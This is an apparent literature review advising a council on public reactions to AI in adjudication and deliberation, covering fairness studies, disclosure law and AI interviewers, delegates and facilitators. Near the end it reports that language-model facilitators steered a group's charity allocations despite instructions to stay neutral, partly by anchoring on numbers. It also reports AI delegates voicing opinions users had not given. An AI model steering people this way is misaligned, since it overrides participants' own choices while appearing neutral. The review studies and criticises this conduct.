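Chen and colleagues asked whether people would find an AI judge fairer if it gave the defendant a hearing. Their first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 US participants. Each read about a man who was refused a refund for a camera, refused bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The judge was either a human or an algorithm, and the man either had a hearing or did not. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider.

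People rated the procedure 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale when the judge was an algorithm. The gap did not differ reliably between the three cases, even though checking a camera lens for a smudge is a far more mechanical task than sentencing someone for manslaughter. This seems at odds with Lee's findings. But the two experiments describe different settings, and Chen and colleagues told all participants that the judge was highly competent, so they had less reason to doubt an algorithm's ability in the harder cases.

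A second experiment, with 5,086 participants, used only the bail case. The averages below follow from the estimates that Chen and colleagues report.

| Judge | Fairness without a hearing | Fairness with a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing helped both the human and the algorithmic judge, so it did not narrow the gap between them. The gap was 0.52 points without a hearing and 0.65 with one, although the increase was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues emphasise the comparison between an algorithm that holds a hearing and a human who doesn't, where the gap was only 0.29. That gap roughly disappears if the algorithm's reasoning is also easy to follow and the human's is not.

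This suggests the council should use human interviewers for the sixty residents and the AI only for the rest of the town, whom nobody would otherwise interview.

Chen and colleagues also investigated why the algorithm seemed less fair. Beliefs about the judge's accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about its thoroughness for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to speak accounted for only 2 per cent. These figures are reliable only if no unmeasured attitude shaped both people's beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings, which the researchers could not check. The participants were also only reading about John, and in Thibaut and Walker's mock trials, people with something at stake cared about features of the procedure that observers ignored. Having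 a chance to speak may therefore matter more to the person talking to the machine than it did to these readers.

### AI proposals and human decisions

Starke and Lünich studied the question for public policy in 2020, with 572 members of a German online panel. Participants read scenarios in which politicians set the European Union's annual budget alone, an AI system set it alone, or politicians passed a budget that an AI system had proposed.

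AI alone did worst. Compared with politicians alone, it lowered ratings of the procedure, such as how fair and appropriate it was, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. When politicians passed the AI's proposal, these ratings did not differ reliably from those for politicians alone. But people's sense that citizens could take part and have influence fell in both cases, by 0.49 points with AI alone and by 0.26 when politicians passed its proposal.

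*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) found the same pattern in a more recent experiment with 1,205 German citizens on choosing sites for wind turbines, with or without AI support for the politicians. Participants thought citizens had slightly less say when AI was involved, but their ratings of the procedure and the result did not detectably differ. Presenting the energy supply as a matter of national security did not detectably change this.

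Having a human make the final decision therefore seems to protect people's view of the procedure better than their feeling of having a say. This is a problem for deliberation, which is meant to give people a say. But the budget scenario may exaggerate the problem, because its AI system drew on "all available data" and nobody asked citizens what they wanted. A system that works from residents' own words might not have the same effect, but neither experiment tested one.

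These results support human oversight more than those of the bonus experiment did. Politicians who vote on a budget can presumably reject it, whereas the staff in the bonus story could change the figures by only 10 per cent. Other research is also mixed. Lünich and colleagues cite Nagtegaal (2021), in which people judged complex decisions fairer when a human and an algorithm made them together than when either decided alone. The safest reading is that human involvement makes a difference when the person has real power over the result, so an official whose only job is to approve the AI's draft may make little difference.

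### An algorithm or the group's own discussion

Every comparison so far is between a machine and another outside authority, but a deliberating group could also settle the matter itself. *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) compared an algorithm with a group's own discussion, which makes it the closest of the older experiments to AI mediation.

They used Spliddit, a free website that divides rent, chores and other things according to mathematical definitions of fairness. To divide rent, each housemate enters the most they would pay for each room. The site then assigns rooms and prices so that, based on those figures, nobody should prefer another person's room and price to their own. To divide chores, people state how many times they would do one task to avoid doing another once, and the site aims to give everyone a workload they regard as equal. Nobody sees what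 the others entered.

In the first study, 55 people in 20 groups divided rent or chores for an imaginary flat, a selection of snacks, or the credit and prize money for a guessing game. On average they rated the results somewhat fair, at about 5 out of 7. But 30 per cent rated the fairness of their own share 4 or lower, and 36 per cent rated the fairness of the group's result that low. Lee and Baykal interviewed everyone to find out why a division with mathematical guarantees could seem unfair.

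Many participants had a different idea of fairness. They wanted equal shares, even where an unequal division would have given people more of what they had asked for. One was pleased to have received more than the others but still called the result unfair. Others would have given way to someone with a good reason, such as a tight budget, but the site asked only how much each person wanted each thing, so nobody could answer, "I'd like the large room, unless she needs it more."

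Translating preferences into numbers caused further problems. Some people exaggerated, for instance by saying they would rather cook ten times than dust once, which skewed the division of tasks for the whole group. Others deliberately misstated their preferences, either to get a better share or to help someone else. The algorithm's guarantees depend on people reporting their preferences accurately, which they often didn't do.

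Nine participants thought the site was fairer than a discussion because a computer has no interests of its own. Fourteen said it spared them an awkward conversation, such as telling someone they had contributed little to the game. Residents with unpopular opinions might value an AI interviewer for similar reasons.

In the second study, Lee and Baykal ran an experiment in which 103 people in 33 groups divided and did the chores needed to prepare a kitchen for a party, such as washing dishes, mopping the floor and sorting rubbish. Sixteen groups divided the work with Spliddit, and 17 had up to ten minutes to divide it by talking. Participants rated the fairness of their own assignment 6.0 out of 7 after a discussion and 4.76 after using Spliddit. This difference of 1.24 points is more than twice the gap between human and AI judges in the bail experiment. Participants also thought discussion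 divided the work more fairly for the group as a whole, and their ratings did not change once they had finished the chores.

The interviews suggest that discussion made people feel responsible for the result. One participant admitted to getting "the short end of the stick" but thought it fair because they had volunteered. People also assumed that the others were content because they had heard them agree. Each group could also decide what counted as a fair way to divide the tasks. One gave everybody a long task and a short one, while others went by experience, so that someone who had worked in kitchens squeezed the lemons.

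Participants who said they usually led group discussions thought discussion was much fairer to the group than the algorithm, while those who described themselves as less influential rated the two about the same. The evidence for this difference was borderline (p = 0.05). The difference did not appear in ratings of people's own assignments, which Lee and Baykal take as a sign that the leaders were not just securing the best jobs for themselves. Even so, a council that asks its most confident residents whether they want an AI facilitator may get a different answer than quieter residents would give.

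When Spliddit made the assignments, participants who could program tended to find their own assignment less fair than other participants found theirs, though this result was also uncertain (p = 0.07). Lee and Baykal had expected programmers to think more highly of the algorithm. The programmers may have expected to control the outcome by adjusting what they entered, and been disappointed.

The experiment did not hold the outcome constant, which weakens it as evidence about losers' consent. People who talked may have ended up with chores they liked better, and the Swedish experiments show that people find a procedure fairer when they get what they want. The participants were also mostly young people, meeting in a university laboratory in small groups of strangers with little at stake. The 1.24-point advantage found among five people dividing the washing-up therefore cannot be used to estimate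 the effect of discussion among sixty residents who disagree about a road.

### Deciding and mediating

Lee and Baykal call Spliddit a mediator, but it made the final division. The groups that used it lost both the chance to talk and the power to decide, so the experiment can't show which loss people minded. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) later explored giving people more control over the algorithm's result.

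A mediator in the strict sense leaves the decision to the group. In Tessler and colleagues' procedure, the Habermas Machine proposes statements, and participants rank them, criticise the winner and rank the revised versions. Participants can also check the draft against what they wrote, whereas job applicants usually can't check how a hiring algorithm works. The older experiments mostly concern machines that judge people who cannot respond, so they probably overstate the objection to a machine that drafts statements for a group.

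Some direct evidence supports this. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies in which consumers chose between recommendations from a human and from an algorithm. People were less averse to algorithms when deciding with someone else than when deciding alone, because they cared more about neutrality. They were also more likely to use an algorithm when the partners' goals differed. Supporters and opponents of the closure might likewise prefer a machine to a chair whom one side suspects of favouring the other, though their preference would not be evidence that the machine was neutral.

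Aversion to AI persists in deliberation, however. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, found an overall AI penalty even though the AI only supported the discussion.

An AI that mediates can also make decisions within individual tasks. The Habermas Machine can generate 32 candidate statements and predict how each participant would rank them before anyone sees the winner. An AI facilitator that mutes a resident for being rude makes a decision about a person, much like the algorithm that evaluated telephone calls in Lee's experiment. If the council adopts an AI draft without letting residents change it, residents could fairly conclude that the AI made the decision.

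So the council should check which decisions each task involves. It can leave scheduling and transcription to the AI with little risk, and can have the AI interview people who would otherwise not be interviewed. Humans should deal with bad behaviour, and the residents or the council should make the final choice. Summarising and drafting fall in between. Having the AI do them saves the most labour but invites the complaint about lost context, and residents' reactions are likely to depend on how much power they have to correct the text.

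| Task | Likely reaction to AI | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots and scheduling sessions | Little objection | Weak to moderate: Lee found no significant gap for similar tasks, but her sample was small |
| Transcribing and translating | Little objection if the AI seems capable | Weak: an inference from the general pattern in Qin and colleagues |
| Interviewing residents | Better than no interview, but less welcome than a human interviewer | Moderate: Chen and colleagues had large samples, but participants only read about a hearing |
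| Summarising and grouping opinions | Worry that context will disappear | Moderate: Newman and colleagues found this worry repeatedly, but about personnel decisions |
| Sharing out speaking time | Mixed, with more support from people who want a neutral chair | Weak: indirect support from Ulqinaku and colleagues and from Lee and Baykal |
| Checking facts | Depends on whether residents believe the AI is accurate | Weak: an inference from the reasons that Chen and colleagues identified |
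| Judging tone or removing a disruptive speaker | Strong objection | Moderate: a very large gap in Lee's experiment on evaluating calls, but a small sample from 2016 |
| Drafting a statement that the group can change | Some unease, but less than if the AI decided | Weak: Starke and Lünich (2020) and Lünich and colleagues tested AI support for politicians, not for citizens |
| Making the final decision | Strong objection, especially if the group could decide for itself | Strongest: Lee and Baykal, Chen and colleagues, and Starke and Lünich all found lower perceived fairness |

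## Telling participants that an AI is involved

Once the council has decided what the AI will do, it has to tell people who have not yet agreed to come. A resident opening the invitation knows that the council plans to use an AI system, but not how well it works. Most experiments on AI mediation begin with people who have already agreed to take part.

### The AI penalty

The best evidence on how people react to being told that an AI is involved is the German survey experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, which found the AI penalty mentioned earlier. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 members of an online panel, using quotas to match the adult population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read about six tasks in an online discussion, drawn at random from a list of twelve that included summarising contributions, translating and flagging disruptive behaviour. The researchers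 randomly attributed three of the six tasks to AI and the other three to humans.

After each description, people rated their interest in joining such a session from 1 ("not at all interested") to 7 ("extremely interested"). They also rated from 1 to 7 their agreement with five statements, including "I trust this process" and "This ensures a fair discussion and policy process". The average of these five ratings measured expected quality.

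Attributing a task to AI lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29. These shifts are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, but a small shift can change many decisions when people are undecided. Respondents were willing to join 47.4 per cent of the sessions with a human in the role and 40.0 per cent of those with an AI, a drop of about one-sixth.

People particularly resisted AI for summarising contributions, highlighting and mapping arguments, and aggregating opinions. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found this surprising, because researchers tend to see summarising as AI's most promising contribution to deliberation and think fact-checking is harder for it. People may object more to AI summaries because a summariser decides how to represent what they said, whereas a fact-checker assesses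 claims about the world. This would fit the complaint about lost context.

The researchers asked people who had shown little or no interest in at least one session to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans.

The penalty depended heavily on what people already thought of AI. The table shows how much the effect of AI changed with each extra point on a seven-point attitude scale. A positive number means a smaller penalty.

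| Attitude or experience | Change in effect on willingness | Change in effect on expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Belief that AI can have human qualities | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Frequency of using AI | +0.03 | 0.00 (not significant) |

On these estimates, someone who rated the risks two points above average would be 0.56 points less willing to join a session with AI than one without it (0.30 + 2 × 0.13), while someone two points below average would be 0.04 points less willing. General attitudes to technology made no detectable difference, so a resident who likes technology may still object.

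Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured the belief in the third row of the table with statements such as "AI can develop a sense of morals and ethics", and people who agreed minded AI less. A council might therefore attract more residents by giving its AI interviewer a name and a warm personality. But any extra trust would come from a belief about the machine's character rather than from anything the council had done to make the process fair.

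The drop in willingness is less certain to appear in other settings. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom about being contacted by a political campaign, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, on an issue they cared about. In both countries people found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and it lowered their trust in the organisation behind it. Their willingness to take part did not fall in the same way. A council that uses AI could therefore recruit enough participants and still lose some of the town's trust.

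### Feeling heard by a machine

Knowing that an AI is involved can also change how people experience a conversation with it. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who people thought wrote it. Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI. The researchers labelled each reply as coming from a human or an AI, sometimes falsely.

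AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people who received accurately labelled replies felt equally heard by humans and AI. Outside raters found that the AI focused on emotional support, while human writers offered more practical suggestions.

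*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants, all of whom received replies written by AI. People rated a reply as more empathic and supportive when it was labelled as human-written. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This suggests that an AI interviewer would do better to check that it has understood the shopkeeper's delivery problem than to tell her it shares her frustration.

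In one study from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 196 students imagined themselves in 20 painful situations and each time picked a reply from one of two truthfully labelled piles, "human" or "AI". They picked the human pile 58 per cent of the time, but the AI replies made them feel more heard, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale.

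Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. In another study, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other writers whom raters had judged highly empathetic, and the AI's advantage was smaller, at 0.21 points. So an AI interviewer might compare well with a bored temporary worker but much less well with a skilled interviewer.

All this research concerns comfort, though, and a comforting reply does nothing to get the shopkeeper's objection to the council.

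### Why participants may like what others refuse

These findings may be compatible with the Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants knew that an algorithm had written some of the statements and still tended to prefer those to a human mediator's. The same person could be reluctant to attend a session and later like the draft it produced. The Germans said whether they would attend a session they had only read about, while the Habermas Machine's participants had already agreed to take part and were comparing finished texts.

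Experience probably explains part of the difference. Wenger and colleagues' participants tended to avoid AI replies but rated them well when they received them, and some of Fulay and colleagues' interviewees found it easier to talk to an AI than to a human who might judge them. Familiarity with AI in general seems to matter much less. In the German data, the drop in willingness would be only about 0.18 points (6 × 0.03) smaller for people who use AI very often than for people who never use it. If experience helps, residents probably need to try the mediator itself, perhaps in a short demonstration at the library.

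Self-selection could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. People who dislike AI can decline a study that uses it, and those who remain will report fewer objections. A small example comes from Wenger and colleagues' study with crisis responders, in which 13 of the 195 participants never chose an AI reply and so never rated one. The average rating of AI replies therefore leaves out the people most determined to avoid them.

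The stakes also differed, because nobody in the Habermas Machine experiments stood to lose a livelihood over a group statement. A resident who does might trust a machine less, but she might also be more determined to attend, whether a person or an AI runs the meeting. The campaign study offers a little support for the second possibility, since it concerned issues that people thought important and the drop in willingness did not appear. However, talking to a campaigner does not commit people to anything.

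Experience has the most direct support of these explanations, but none of the studies rules out self-selection. A council should therefore not assume that attending would win sceptics over, since the evidence of satisfaction comes mostly from people who attended.

### A contented but unrepresentative group

Selective refusal can distort a mini-public even when everyone who attends is happy with it. Suppose the council invites 2,000 residents chosen by lot, of whom 800 are worried about AI and 1,200 are not. With human mediators, 5 per cent of each group would accept. With an AI mediator, acceptance would fall to 2.5 per cent among the worried residents and stay at 5 per cent among the others. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the worried residents and 40 per cent of the others oppose closing the high street, and that those who accept oppose it at the same rate as their group.

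| Mediator | Worried residents who accept | Other residents who accept | Share of acceptors opposed to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 60 | 52% |
| AI | 20 | 60 | 47.5% |

The town narrowly opposes the closure, but residents willing to attend the AI-mediated meetings narrowly support it. If the council draws its sixty members from those who accept, it will get an average of 28 or 29 opponents instead of 31. A survey at the last session could show high satisfaction and no sign of an AI penalty, because the people who felt it most had stayed at home.

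In this example, acceptance falls from 100 people to 80, which is slightly more than stated willingness fell in the German experiment. The link between worry about AI and opposition to the closure is invented. It might be weak for a road scheme and much stronger for a question about surveillance or automation. Without a link, selective refusal would not shift the balance of opinion on the closure, but it would still leave many residents with fewer people like themselves among the participants.

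Organisers usually correct for uneven turnout by setting quotas for age, gender and education. These quotas may not balance attitudes to AI, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe the divide over AI as cutting across familiar social divides. The council could add a question about AI to the reply form and reserve 24 of the sixty seats for worried residents, in line with their share of the town. If 2.5 per cent of worried residents accept, it would have to invite 960 of them, and so 2,400 residents in all, twice as many as with human mediation. Even then, the worried residents who accept may hold milder views than those who refuse, so the council should also ask people who decline why they did so and what they think of the closure.

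The trial described earlier, which assigns groups to a human or an AI mediator, cannot detect this loss if everyone in it has already agreed to accept either kind of mediator. To measure the loss, the council would have to vary what the invitation says.

### The cost of concealment

Telling participants that an AI is involved can lower both turnout and trust, but hiding it risks a larger loss of trust if someone else reveals it. Schilke and Reimann, in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), report thirteen experiments in which people had less trust in supervisors, professors, investment funds and others who disclosed using AI. The loss occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

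Whether concealing the AI would benefit even a cynical organiser depends on the chance of discovery. If exposure did twice as much damage as disclosure, concealment would do more expected damage once that chance passed one half. A public body should expect the chance to be well above that, because its contracts and invoices leave a record, its staff talk, and sixty residents will compare their experiences. Discovery is also most likely after the decision, when the losing side has the most reason to look into how the council reached it.

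Hiding AI's involvement can fail even if no one exposes it. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants suspected that AI had helped with a reply labelled as human, and so found it less empathic and supportive. As people get used to machine-written prose, more of them will suspect AI involvement, even in text that a council officer wrote unaided.

Hiding the AI's involvement would defeat the purpose even if participants never found out. If the shopkeeper accepts the closure because she believes a person weighed her evidence, she has accepted a process that did not take place. Deception also breaks Leventhal's rule of ethicality.

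In the European Union, concealment may also be illegal. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, companies that provide AI systems which interact directly with people must design them to tell those people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act* (2026), explains that the provider must prove that it was obvious and that the exception should be read narrowly. The exception would probably not cover a fluent AI voice on the telephone.

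The system's user, which here would be the council, has a second duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that it is artificially generated. This is not required if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) mentions an extension for systems that generate synthetic content, but that extension ended on 2 December 2026.

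A cautious council should therefore do more than the law requires. An official could review an AI-drafted group statement, take responsibility for it and lawfully publish it without a label, but residents might feel deceived if they later learned that an AI had drafted it. Councils outside the EU need to check their own country's rules. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that regulation in the United States and the United Kingdom is also moving towards compulsory disclosure of AI-generated political content.

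Disclosing AI involvement is a limited safeguard. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although most people believed the label. Participants who know that an AI wrote a draft may be swayed by it as easily as those who don't.

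### Wording the invitation

Residents who are told only that the process "uses AI" may overestimate the AI's role. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The label made people doubt headlines, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them, because readers assumed that AI had written them entirely. An invitation should therefore name each task the AI will perform and each task people will do themselves.

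Detailed disclosure also helped in a crowdfunding experiment reported in *How to Disclose?* (2026). Potential backers thought a project's creator more competent when the disclosure was explicit about the use of AI, and this made them more willing to pledge money. They were still much less willing to back projects that relied heavily on AI. Backers are judging a product, so the result may not carry over to a council.

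Reassuring phrases seem to help less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann told people that AI had only proofread a text, or that a human had reviewed its output. In the first experiment in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as coming from both a human and an AI as no more reliable or empathic than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. The council should mention human review because residents need to know about it, but should not expect this to prevent the loss of trust.

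The people Fulay and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how the system was built, whether anyone had tested it for bias and whether they could check its summaries against the transcripts. Some had avoided sensitive subjects because they were unsure about anonymity. The council could answer the most pressing of these questions in the letter itself and the technical ones on a linked page. For example:

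"An AI system will phone you for a 20-minute interview. You can tick the box below if you would rather speak to a person. The AI will summarise what you say, and you can correct the summary before anyone else reads it. Council staff will chair the meetings. The AI will then draft a joint statement, which you and the other residents can change or reject. The council will make the final decision and explain it in writing."

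The council commits itself to everything it says in such a letter, so it should settle the procedure before writing it. The letter also avoids praising the technology. In the campaign study, people reacted badly to contact that openly tried to persuade them, so a paragraph on the benefits of AI could put residents off.

The tick box is the most useful part for people who dislike AI, because it lets them object and still take part. But if human interviewers are more sympathetic or write fuller summaries, the two groups will be treated unequally, so both kinds of interview should use the same questions and the same form of summary. The box doesn't help a resident who objects to an AI drafting the statement. She would need a human-drafted alternative, or at least confidence that the group can reject the draft.

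Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest studying whether people accept real invitations, and councils are well placed to do this. A council could randomly send each person one of two truthful invitations, such as one with the tick box and one without, and compare acceptance rates. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 4 per cent would take about 6,700 letters of each version. That is too many for most towns, so this test too would need several councils.

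## Collecting views and facilitating the discussion

Residents who accept the invitation give their views first to an interviewer and then to one another. In the example letter, council staff chair the meetings, but sixty residents make twelve groups of five. A council with only a few trained chairs may want an AI facilitator for the remaining groups, or a chatbot that prepares residents so that their discussion needs less chairing. Either would affect how residents exercise their voice.

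### Preparing people to speak

The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that much deliberation happens inside a person's own head. Some psychologists reply that people who reason alone mostly gather support for what they already believe. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could make preparation for group discussion more useful. They put 1,173 people in the United States into 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

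Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot. It asked for the main reason behind their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were not to persuade anyone, praise a position or try to make people less extreme. Other participants answered the same questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then held a ten-minute text discussion without AI.

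Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates how fully speakers justify their positions, how they treat counterarguments and whether they look for common ground. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had prepared alone. Preparing alone made no detectable difference compared with watching the video. The chatbot's advantage over the video was larger (0.38) in groups whose members disagreed, and close to zero in groups with no opposing views.

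Gemma 4, the language model that ran the chatbot, also did the scoring, so it may have given higher scores to arguments that its own questions had shaped. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores, and human ratings of 108 messages correlated fairly well with Gemma 4's total scores (0.70). But human and model ratings of respect for the groups affected by a policy hardly correlated (0.05). The evidence that people argued more fully is therefore stronger than the evidence that they treated others with more respect.

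It also provides little evidence about perceived legitimacy. Li and colleagues asked participants whether they felt heard, but the effects they report concern discussion quality and people's attitudes to the policy and to their opponents. Just after preparing, chatbot users reported slightly more empathy with opponents than people who had prepared alone, but most such differences faded after the groups talked.

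While preparing for the discussion, 13.8 per cent of chatbot users switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral about the policy, compared with 6.4 per cent of people who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved about as far, and in the same direction, in all three conditions. The chatbot apparently brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway.

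Timing still matters when a council uses AI interviews to collect opinions. If the interviewer asks the shopkeeper to imagine the case for closing the street before asking for her view, it will record a view that it helped to form. It should record her opinion first and offer that exercise afterwards. She would still make her own case at the meeting, so the preparation would not reduce her process control.

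### Delegates that speak for absent residents

An AI system could speak for residents who cannot come to every meeting. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which AI delegates deliberate for their users. The delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It regularly checks the open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. There it writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the candidate group statements. Users can edit or withdraw anything the delegate has written, but they may not know about a discussion when the delegate joins it.

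Speaking through someone else can count as having a voice, as it did for participants in Thibaut and Walker's mock trials, who spoke through lawyers. But a lawyer normally asks the client about the case, while an AI delegate working from old notes may give an opinion on a question its user has never considered.

The opinions on the website suggest that this is a practical problem. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with higher scores meaning more similar texts. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The language model's general tendencies may have filled gaps in the delegate's information about its user.

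The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and users weren't randomly assigned to give one. Varied opinions also aren't necessarily accurate. Even so, sameness among opinions is a particular danger for people with unusual objections. If the shopkeeper's delegate wrote that local businesses have "concerns about access", the council would count the shopkeeper as having spoken without learning that her supplier can only come at ten in the morning.

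The website emails users once a week about one thing their delegate has done. A language model selects the action it rates most likely to misrepresent the user, based on the delegate's notes. This check can catch actions that conflict with the notes, but not errors in the notes themselves. Correcting the delegate is also of little use once the council has decided.

A council could use delegates more cautiously, for people who would otherwise miss a session. The delegate would interview the resident about that session's question, and the resident would approve a short statement for the chair to read out. That would preserve most of what people value in having a say. If a delegate joined discussions on its own initiative, its contributions would be estimates of the resident's opinion. The council should label them as estimates and not count the resident as having taken part.

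### A live facilitator with real money at stake

The charity study by Parisi and colleagues is the most detailed test of a language model guiding live discussion. In two experiments, 879 participants in groups of three helped decide how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with a different set of three charities in each. Members divided a budget privately, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then divided it privately again. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went.

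The first experiment, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. Every group tried all three conditions, in random order. One facilitator summarised what people had said and pointed out where they agreed. The other looked for problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and mostly asked questions.

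| Second experiment, averages per discussion | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in agreement (points out of 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Participants' messages | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Participants' words | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Facilitator's words | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in messages per person | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Feeling heard (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

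Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, but there was little room for improvement. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with all three members choosing practically the same division. The members had the same information, nothing personal to lose and an incentive to agree, so the result is weak evidence about whether a facilitator could help residents whose interests conflict.

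Participants said they preferred the facilitated rounds more often than chance would predict. People who cared more about how the money was allocated were less likely to prefer the unfacilitated round (a correlation of −0.32). Residents with strong feelings about the high street might therefore welcome a facilitator, although caring about a donation is different from fearing for one's business.

Facilitation also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The facilitators steered the allocation, even though they were instructed to be neutral.

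Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory because they did not design the experiment to detect steering. Checking nine charities under two facilitators involves 18 comparisons, so a large difference may appear by luck. But both differences had p-values below 0.001, which stay below 0.02 when multiplied by 18 to correct for the number of comparisons, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The p-values may be too low if the calculation treated members of the same group as independent.

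The questionnaire had no item on trust, so the claim that participants trusted the process more when facilitators steered the result seems to rest on their preference for facilitated rounds. The closest measures in the appendix, feeling heard and how well the group worked together, both averaged 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. The study does support the more limited conclusion that people can prefer a facilitator that is steering them.

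### How a repeated number becomes an anchor

An anchor is a number that pulls later judgements towards it, even when people have little reason to rely on it. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that facilitators created anchors by restating proposals far from what the rest of the group wanted.

In one discussion, a participant suggested giving two animal charities 40 per cent each and an orphans' charity 20 per cent. A second participant had split everything between the animal charities but offered to change. The facilitator repeated both proposals and pointed out that the second would leave the orphans' charity with nothing. The first participant then said that 50 per cent for each animal charity would be fine too. The facilitator proposed 50, 50 and 0, asked each member in turn to confirm it, and announced a unanimous decision.

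Nobody objected, and the group may well have reached the same result without the facilitator. But the facilitator had turned a participant's tentative remark into a formal proposal and left out the participant's offer to change it. Once the facilitator had asked everyone to confirm the proposal, anyone who wanted to give something to the orphans had to delay a nearly complete agreement. A participant who repeated the same numbers would have had less influence than the facilitator, because the others would have known whose preference they were hearing.

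A facilitator can also supply the anchor. In another discussion, the GPT-5 mini facilitator opened by offering three ready-made divisions, and one participant picked one of them. The facilitator then calculated averages and asked people to accept them. When someone accepted an average, it used that number as the person's own preference in the next calculation. Time ran out before the group agreed.

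The same thing could happen on the high street. Suppose four residents are discussing how many hours a day delivery vans should have access, and they favour 2, 2, 3 and 8 hours, an average of 3.75. The facilitator says that the group is "considering up to 8 hours", and the first three residents each move a quarter of the way towards 8. Their preferences become 3.5, 3.5 and 4.25, and the average rises to about 4.8. The gap between the highest and lowest preferences shrinks from 6 hours to 4.5, so an evaluation that measured only agreement would count the facilitator's influence as a success.

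Restating numbers may not fully explain the steering, because the women's charity lost more under the facilitator that mostly asked questions than under the one that summarised. Parisi and colleagues did not test a facilitator that was forbidden to repeat numbers, which would have shown how much of the steering came from repetition. Their facilitators ran on small, fast models from 2025 with fairly simple instructions, so the size of the effect may differ with newer systems. Repeating numbers will probably still be a risk, since that risk depends on how people respond to them.

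### Feeling included and being included

Many participants who preferred a facilitator praised it for including everyone. Parisi and colleagues counted 90 such comments about the summarising facilitator and 106 about the questioning one. Yet the table above shows no sign that speaking became more even, a mismatch that Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion". In 225 discussions, the questioning facilitator identified 251 occasions to invite quieter members to speak but did not always do so, and the variance in messages per person barely changed.

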